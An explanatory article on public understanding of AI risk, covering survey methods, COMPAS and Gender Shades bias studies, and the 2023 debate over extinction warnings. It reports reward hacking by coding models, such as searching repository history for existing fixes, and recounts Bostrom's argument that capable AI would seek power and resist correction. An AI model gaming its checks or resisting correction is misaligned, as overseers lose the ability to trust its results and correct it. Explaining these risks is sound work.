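# Public understanding of advanced AI risk, and of the difference between alignment, bias and ethics work

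## What alignment, bias and ethics work are, and how public understanding is measured

Several fields with overlapping names study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, usually advanced ones, though some authors use the term for all harm from AI. Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outputs that disadvantage some groups, and fairness researchers measure and reduce it. AI ethics is a wider field of research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and power in how people build and use AI.

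Safety researchers are often most concerned about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Bias and ethics researchers mostly study immediate harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as discrimination, misinformation, privacy loss and job loss. People can worry about any of these problems without knowing that a field exists to study them, which is one reason polls on the subject are easy to misread.

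### A flawed reward and an unfair hiring model

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system makes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score (the "reward") is meant to measure how well the system does what the developers want, but sometimes the system can raise the score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking.

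Coding models, for example, are usually rewarded when their code passes automatic tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports that on hard problems leading models often earn the reward by finding the answer instead of deriving it. Even in an environment where the answer could not leak, nearly every model looked for it, for instance by searching a project's history for the programmers' existing fix. Results from other tests are milder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for two models by the AI company Anthropic to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model.

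A model that cheats when asked to fix a software bug does little damage, but alignment researchers worry that the same gap between what is scored and what is intended could persist in systems whose work nobody can check. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this work back to philosophers of existential risk. They say the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, including reward hacking.

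*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested whether language models screening job applications treat equally qualified applicants differently depending on their names. It covered fourteen models, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Among OpenAI's later models, the gap reversed to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024 and vanished by 2026.

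The 2023 result has a human precedent. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a study in which applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more interview callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. A model trained on such employers' records can learn the same bias. If its task was to predict whom recruiters would call, it may be following its instructions well even though its predictions are biased.

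Fairness researchers measure that gap and try to close it. Ethics researchers also ask whether the rejected applicant can find out why, whom she can hold responsible, and whether the company should automate the decision at all. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a social system that builds old inequities into software and spreads them.

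### Why the borders are unclear

The word "alignment" makes the fields harder to tell apart because it means agreement with something but doesn't specify what. Roytburg and Miller find that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. The problem of control is whether the system does what its operators want, and the problem of justice is whose wants those are and who had no say in them.

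In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three meanings of "AI alignment" in the technical literature. A system may count as aligned when it reliably does the task its users set, when its use does not create or worsen undesirable social trends, or when it does not pursue goals that would lead to a takeover from humans. The phrase first appeared around 2016 among researchers concerned with takeover, and then spread. In 2022, OpenAI described language models as misaligned in its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, because they could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text.

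The meanings can even conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want models that make fewer factual errors, but someone worried about takeover may object, as Jha and colleagues point out, that this makes the models more competent, which is dangerous without specific countermeasures.

The meaning of "safety" is no clearer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, which clearly covers the biased hiring model. Safety is also confused with alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to this because a system can meet a well-intentioned specification exactly and still hurt people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a similar position and cites work on how alignment methods can also serve censorship and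 manipulation.

Training a chatbot to refuse requests for racist jokes falls under every label. It is alignment because it makes the chatbot behave as its developers intend. It is safety in the broad sense because it prevents harm, and it is bias work because it reduces output that demeans one group of people. It is also a matter for AI ethics because somebody had to decide which jokes count as racist, and a user who disagrees may want to know who decided and how to appeal.

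Researchers use the labels loosely. In *Alignment and safety part one*, a researcher recalls a colleague who said they did "just" alignment and none of "that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Yet the communities mostly work separately, and 83.1% of the collaborations that Roytburg and Miller counted were between authors from the same side. A member of the public who mixes up "alignment" and "ethics" may therefore be confused, or may have picked up one of several correct usages. A fair test of public knowledge has to describe the work, such as controlling a very capable system or checking a hiring tool for racial gaps, and not rely on the labels alone.

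### What a survey can measure

Polls on AI risk measure at least four things, and headlines tend to call all of them "awareness" or "concern".

The simplest measure is whether people have heard of a risk. Most published figures don't measure even that, because they concern AI in general. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of polling mostly from the United States and Britain, cite an August 2023 poll in which 33% of US adults had heard a lot about AI and 56% a little. Those figures don't show whether people had heard of extinction risk or biased hiring. Asking "have you heard that AI could cause extinction?" is a flawed test because the question itself introduces people to the idea. Some researchers therefore measure unprompted awareness, the share of people who name a risk when the question does not mention it. This method undercounts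 awareness. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on one such survey ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), acknowledges that people may know the claims about AI but leave it out of their top three threats because they think others are likelier, so the survey misses them.

Surveys usually measure worry by prompted concern, the share of people who say they are worried once the question has named the risk. Dreksler and colleagues report that, among roughly a thousand registered US voters in 2023, 81% were very or extremely concerned about the use of AI to hack their personal data, 56% about racial or gender bias and 50% about human extinction. In June of that year, Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, polled US adults on how much AI troubled them in daily life and estimated that most did not actively worry about its negative effects. Both findings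 can be true, because a person can find extinction very concerning when a pollster brings it up but not think about it otherwise.

Surveys can also measure how AI ranks among the things people fear. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* concerns a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more urgent, so they may still have had some worry about AI. In polls that compare AI with other dangers, it mostly ranks low. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 28% of Americans and 20% of Britons in early 2023 saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years, and every other danger on the list scored higher.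 In a later report on Britain, Rethink Priorities also found that the public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

Researchers measure knowledge less often than other parts of public understanding, and they especially neglect knowledge of the field that studies a risk. Surveys usually ask people to rate their own understanding, and people tend to overrate it. In 2023, 67% of US respondents agreed that they had a good understanding of AI. People do less well when tested. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it just meant robots. In 2018, only 28% of US adults knew that Netflix and Amazon recommendations use AI. These tests predate ChatGPT, and people have presumably learned something since. None of these surveys covered what alignment researchers do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*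 (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that the empirical ones hardly covered artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), which is the main subject of much safety research.

Researchers also conflate these measures. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports a score for "explicit AI risk awareness". The score is based on how concerned people say they are about twelve named risks, on a scale of 1 to 5, so someone who had studied all twelve and found them overblown would get a low awareness score.

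### How the question moves the answer

After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% picked the economy when the question listed five issues, but 35% named it when people answered in their own words. In the open version, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% in the closed version. A list mostly shows how people choose among the issues a pollster thought of. *Question Wording*, from AAPOR, the professional association of US pollsters, recommends open questions for learning what is on people's minds.

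Survey results about AI change a good deal when the questions are open-ended. Dreksler and colleagues describe a study in which almost 15,000 German adults said in their own words which AI issues had concerned them most. Respondents rarely mentioned discrimination and fairness. Among the ethical concerns, the most common was whether people can control AI, followed by surveillance and privacy.

People also answer differently when asked how concerned they are about a risk than when asked how likely it is. The concern question is less clear because, as Dreksler and colleagues note, it rarely makes clear whether people should consider the odds or only how bad the outcome would be if it happened. On the second reading, almost everyone should be very concerned about extinction, including people who think it impossible. Answers to likelihood questions vary so widely that accurate reports can give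 very different impressions depending on which summary they use. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%.

The choice and number of answer options also affect poll results. In 2002 Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the option read "the war on terrorism" instead, 52% chose it. People also favour options near the top of a written list and near the end of a list read to them over the telephone, and Pew advises against offering more than four or five options in most cases. If a poll on AI splits immediate harms into six options but lists existential risk as one, that design partly determines the result.

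A more basic difference is that rating questions let people be very concerned about everything, as many are, while forced choices limit how many risks they can pick. The US voters above rated each danger separately, and bias (56%) came out slightly ahead of extinction (50%). In a British survey from August and September 2023, people could pick at most three of nine risks. Of those surveyed, 34% chose humans losing control of AI and 14% chose biased outcomes, which tied for last place. With three picks among nine risks, the average risk could not score above 33%, which partly explains the low numbers. That ceiling does not explain the reversed order, which may reflect the country and the wording as well as the format. Polls can therefore be used to argue either that the public cares more about bias than about extinction or the reverse.

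People answering the same survey question can interpret "AI" differently. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a research newsletter, asked 500 US adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then interviewed them about what they had pictured. Of those who had thought only of their own use, 62% said yes, compared with 31% of those who had also thought about society. The gap is large, though this is one small study in which an AI system conducted the interviews.

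### Who answers, and the margin of error

A probability sample draws people at random from the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for small payments. Panels are cheap, and most studies of AI opinion use them. Dreksler and colleagues had information on the sampling methods of 112 such studies. Of these, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and used quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the population, and 43% recruited online without such a correction.

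For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a share is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share (0.5 for 50%) and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest at p = 0.5. With n = 300 it is 1.96 × √(0.25/300) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points either way, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from about 44% to 56%. With n = 2,500 it is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,500) = 0.0196, about 2 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Comparing two polls is harder still: if each has 300 respondents and a result near 50%, the margin on the change between them is about 8 points, and a rise of 5 points may be nothing but noise.

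The margin-of-error formula covers only the chance error in random sampling. It does not cover selection bias, the error that arises when the people who join a panel differ from those who do not. Suppose a fifth of the population uses chatbots heavily, and 30% of these heavy users worry about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true figure is then 46%. If heavy users make up half of an online panel, which is plausible for people who fill in web surveys for money, a poll of 2,500 panelists will show 40%, plus or minus 2 points, which is 6 points below the true figure. Recruiting 25,000 people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but not the bias. Weighting can correct the bias, but only if the pollster knows to weight by chatbot use, knows the real share of heavy users, and has heavy users on the panel who think like those outside it.

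## To 2022: two kinds of worry about AI reach the public separately

Fear of losing control of AI reached the public through films, a philosopher's book and warnings from famous people. Concern about biased algorithms came from journalists and researchers who tested products that courts and companies were already using. Until 2022 few events brought the two together, and someone could follow one issue in the news for years without hearing much about the other.

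### Loss of control: films, a book and two famous men

Films made the idea of machines turning on people familiar long before anyone worked on preventing it. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a detailed argument for this worry in his book *Superintelligence*. He claimed that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any goal. He added that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if somebody switches the machine off. A very capable system with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, even if the goal was only to make paperclips. Bostrom thought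 people should work out how to control such a system before building it, because they might get only one attempt.

This argument does not require the machine to hate anyone, which is the main difference from *The Terminator*. HAL is a better illustration. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) quotes a scientist who blames HAL's killings on a specification error, since the system ranked the mission above the crew's lives.

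Many more people probably heard Bostrom's conclusion from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking than read his book. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he called AI our biggest existential threat. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, and their warnings, a sentence or two long, were too short to include Bostrom's reasons. A reader who knew only the headlines and *The Terminator* could easily conclude that the worry was about evil robots.

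### COMPAS: two ways to be fair

In May 2016 the US non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts were using to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, told the reporters that education and employment were among the factors but kept the calculation secret, so defendants could not check their own scores.

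The story opened with two arrests in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 41-year-old white man with a record of armed robbery had shoplifted some tools. COMPAS rated her high risk and him low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

Two cases prove little, so the reporters also compared defendants' scores with their criminal records over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

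| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positives: share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives: share of those who did reoffend who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the scores biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly scored as a risk. Northpointe replied that a score meant roughly the same thing whoever received it, since 63% and 59% are close. Statisticians call a score calibrated when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

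Both sides were right about the numbers, and a little algebra explains how. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends and the tool misses a share m of them. It then correctly flags p(1−m) of the group. If a share v of everyone it flags goes on to reoffend, it must also wrongly flag p(1−m)(1−v)/v. Dividing by the 1−p who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v × (1−m)

Northpointe wanted the people flagged as high risk to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, while ProPublica wanted equal false positive rates and equal miss rates. If the groups match on Northpointe's measure and on miss rates, their false positive rates can match only if their overall reoffending rates do too. In ProPublica's data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended. Even if 61% of flagged people reoffended and the tool missed 35% of reoffenders in both groups, the false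 positive rates would be 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, which is most of the gap ProPublica found. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved versions of this result in 2016. When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups, unless it predicts perfectly.

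This doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair. A judge may mostly want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. Measuring p is also a problem, because records show whom the police caught. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in p comes from policing, and a score that looks calibrated may reproduce the effect of that policing.

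ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a cutoff date that had left too many reoffenders in the sample, which lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the widely reported disparity remains.

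### Gender Shades and the Gebru dispute

The next well-known test, *Gender Shades* (2018), was simpler to understand. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, examined three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and counted the programs' mistakes.

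| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was wrong about 6.3% of the faces overall, but that figure understated the problem because the errors were concentrated in particular combinations of sex and skin tone. Testing by sex alone or by skin tone alone would also have understated it.

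The study tested programs that label a face, though news reports often described it as a test of facial recognition, which strictly means matching a face to a name. Mislabeling a face is a different failure from the police arresting the wrong person. But the finding was harder to dispute than the one about COMPAS, because everyone in the photographs had a known correct label and a company could reduce its errors on darker-skinned women without making more errors on anyone else. Microsoft and IBM announced improved versions within months.

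In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several co-authors had written a paper about large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from text that nobody has properly examined, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

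Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Most of the coverage was about whether a company can be trusted to employ its own critics and how Google treated a prominent Black woman. Less of it dealt with the paper's technical claims. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recount an earlier dispute in which Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees and civil society groups objected to two members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the head of a drone company. People who learned about AI ethics from these disputes would have associated it with racial justice and corporate power, and had little reason to connect it with Bostrom's paperclip scenario.

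### The first charge of distraction

Some researchers did connect the two worries, but saw them as competing for attention. In October 2016 Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, and the law professor Ryan Calo published a comment in *Nature* called *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use in places such as hospitals and courtrooms. COMPAS was one of their examples. They said there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect the people subject to them over time, and proposed studying these effects at every stage, from design to use, drawing on fields such as law, sociology and anthropology.

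This is the earliest well-known form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about, or action on, immediate harms. Crawford and Calo made two claims that need different evidence. They gave good examples to support the first, that too few people were studying the effects of deployed systems. Their second claim was that fear of the far future was to blame, but they did not measure this. To show it, they would have needed some idea of what the distracted researchers would otherwise have done. A computer scientist who stopped thinking about superintelligence might have taken up fairness, or might have returned to work unrelated to immediate harms, such as improving advertisements. Their complaint was about researchers, so evidence about the public or the press can test only an extended version of it.

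### What the newspapers covered

If fear of runaway AI was crowding out everything else, news coverage would probably show it. Fast and Horvitz (2016) provide the longest record in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed.

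Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular summary of the study, reports that the share of articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the study's thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015.

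That increase started from very little. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year on average. Some may be mistakes, because one worker's tick was enough to count a paragraph. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81% of the ticked paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The researchers also trained a program on the newspaper data and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit. Mentions of loss of control became more common there too from 2010 to 2015. This is some evidence that the trend went beyond one newspaper, although Reddit's users are a poor sample of the public.

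The study has a bigger limitation for testing the distraction hypothesis, because the list of fears that workers could tick had no entry for bias or discrimination. The list included loss of control, job losses, military uses, slow progress and several others. It also included "absence of appropriate ethics", but this meant that AI itself lacks moral reasoning. Fast and Horvitz give the example of a 2015 article on why Musk and Hawking worried about machines without morals. A story about AI that mentioned "ethics" at that time might therefore have been about loss of control.

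Two later studies looked at more of the press. Chuan, Tsai and Cho, in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), analysed five large US newspapers from 2009 to 2018. The articles were mainly about business and technology, and they mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, in *AI in the headlines* (2020), looked only at coverage of ethical issues, which they judged fairly realistic and practical in focus but shallow. On this evidence, a typical newspaper article about AI before ChatGPT was about a product or a company, not killer robots.

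In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars, from computer scientists to specialists in literature, about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars said that popular stories present AI as either a disaster or a miracle cure, which hides what the technology does. They mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. Several complained that such films leave out the designers and operators, which makes the machine look responsible for decisions that people made. One pointed out that much useful AI runs in factories, farms and postal sorting, where storytellers and ordinary people spend little time. Others thought that superintelligence made for vivid stories and drew attention away from more pressing problems.

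Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about popular stories, not the stories themselves, and they did not interview the public. The experts may still have been right about films while Ouchchy and colleagues were right about newspapers, since many people who have seen *The Terminator* never read a technology page. But the experts also listed surveillance and privacy among the dominant stories, citing the scandal in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, so at least one immediate harm was reaching the public. One scientist dismissed the threat to jobs and to humanity, arguing that no system could do anything like what most humans can do, a claim that was much easier to make in 2020.

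### What Americans thought in 2018

There is little survey evidence from these years. The most useful source is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), because they asked the same people about both kinds of worry in the same format. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults for them, selected from its opt-in panel to match the population. Each person read descriptions of five problems, drawn at random from thirteen, and said how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each one carefully over the next ten years.

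| Problem | Share answering "very important" | Rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 64% | 1 |
| Surveillance | 59% | 4 |
| Bias in hiring | 57% | 7 |
| Value alignment | 56% | 8 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 9 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 53% | 13 |

Surveillance, both kinds of bias and value alignment fall within 2.5 points of one another, too close to tell which Americans thought most important. Between 738 and 807 people rated each problem, so even with a random sample the margin of error on each share would be about 3.5 points. The survey does suggest that people cared somewhat more about privacy than about a catastrophic failure.

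The problems differed more in how likely people thought they were. People rated privacy, surveillance, cyber attacks and online manipulation as the most likely. They rated value alignment and hiring bias about 7 points lower on average, and criminal justice bias and critical failure about another 5 points lower. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering the top four widely at the time. The survey was run two months after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica. The ratings would fit agenda-setting, in which the amount of coverage an issue gets changes how important people think it is, but a single survey can't show that the coverage was the cause.

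The descriptions matter too. Respondents read under "value alignment" that AI might unintentionally act against its users' values, "such as physically harming people", which could describe a clumsy household robot. The item closest to existential risk, critical systems failure, came last. It covered accidents with military systems or infrastructure that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe think respondents rated it low because it seemed improbable, since it would obviously be the worst outcome on the list. The two bias items may have scored lower because their descriptions also mentioned that AI could make less biased decisions than humans, while the alignment item mentioned no comparable benefit.

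Ratings differed more between groups of respondents than between problems. Among Americans over 73, 85% called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated all of the problems lower. Groups that worried more tended to worry more about nearly everything. If worry about runaway AI displaced worry about bias, some groups might rate one high and the other low. The results are only weak evidence against this distraction hypothesis, because nobody had to choose between the problems.

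Zhang and Dafoe also tested the effect of the famous warnings. They divided respondents into four groups of about 500, two of which read that an AI arms race between the United States and China could end in catastrophe. One version ended with Musk predicting a third world war, and the other with Hawking warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. Among those who read the Musk version, 20% opposed spending more on military AI and 46% supported it, compared with 14% and 49% in a control group that read no warning. The Hawking version had no detectable effect.

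Four years before ChatGPT, the survey also asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of existing by 2028. Choosing from a list of outcomes, 12% expected the result to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. Few people thought of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. When a December 2022 survey asked Americans to name threats that could cause human extinction, 7% mentioned AI.

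## 2023: extinction warnings make headlines and critics call them a distraction

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had tried a program that could write essays and computer code on request. By the following spring, warnings about more powerful successors had made international news. Researchers who had spent years documenting biased algorithms publicly objected to these warnings. The complaint that Crawford and Calo had made about their colleagues in 2016 became a dispute about what the public should worry about.

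### Two warnings and the replies to them

The first warning came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 2,000 people signed within days, among them Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

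The letter mixed both kinds of worry, with questions about machines spreading propaganda and automating jobs alongside one about nonhuman minds that might replace us. Several of the proposed policies, such as watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm, would have applied to products already on sale. But the letter contained nothing about bias or discrimination, even though its first note cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

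Gebru and her co-authors replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), which she had founded after leaving the company. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

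Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was overstated, since they had just endorsed one of its proposals on synthetic media. They were right that it left out exploited workers and copied data. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it might lead people to blame the machine for harm rather than the company that built it. Some scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had made the same complaint about films. One co-author, Margaret Mitchell, stated the moral objection more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

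In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a CNN interview in which Hinton distinguished his concerns from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". The Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems.

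The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. The statement began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement did not call for a halt to anything, which presumably made it easier for the head of an AI company to sign than the March letter. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They did not ask anyone to neglect other risks. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said governments also had to deal with immediate risks, including misinformation and malicious use.

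The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), posted a day later, argued that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. It asked why signatories who did not believe this considered the risk as pressing as a continuing pandemic, or a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. This argument leaves out people who think the danger is a decade away but that preparing for it will take about as long.

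In late June the editors of *Nature* joined the critics with "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who wrote a reply, quotes their conclusion in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also objected that such talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate (summarised in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

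In August, Alex Hanna, the DAIR Institute's director of research, and Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, made the case to general readers in the Scientific American article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. The magazine printed the article the following February under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

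### The critics' argument in steps

The critics differed in emphasis, but their case runs roughly as follows:

1. The public, governments and funders have limited attention and money for the problems of AI.
2. Extinction scenarios are speculative.
3. Researchers and journalists have documented the harms that AI does now, which fall mostly on people with little power.
4. The scenarios suit the companies that voice them, because they make the companies' products look powerful and turn regulators toward the future.
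5. Talk of extinction therefore takes attention and money away from present harms, and people should concentrate on those harms instead.

The claim about present harms is empirical and has the best support. Hanna and Bender could point to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care, and ProPublica and *Gender Shades* had published measurements years before. Who suffers most is also an empirical question. But whether these harms should come before an uncertain danger to everyone is a moral judgement that a count of victims can't settle.

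Calling extinction risk from AI "speculative" combines a factual claim with a judgement about priorities. The factual claim is that AI will not, or probably will not, become able to destroy humanity. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of researchers argued that a superintelligent system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them, which would give humanity many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system much better than people at planning and persuasion might find ways around that dependence. Hanna and Bender based their doubts on existing models, which they compared to Magic 8 Balls, with no understanding or ability to reason. Even if they were right about the models of 2023, that would not show what later models could do. A danger can also deserve attention when it is unlikely, just as people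 insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

Few dispute that attention is limited, but the critics, like Crawford and Calo before them, also need to show that attention to extinction would otherwise have gone to present harms. That may depend on whose attention it is. A newspaper reader can worry about both, and one may remind her of the other. A parliamentary committee with four days for hearings has to choose its witnesses. A foundation has to choose its grants, though the money it spends on alignment might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than to work on AI's present harms. These are separate empirical questions, and in 2023 neither side had tested any of them properly. The first large experiments on readers came later.

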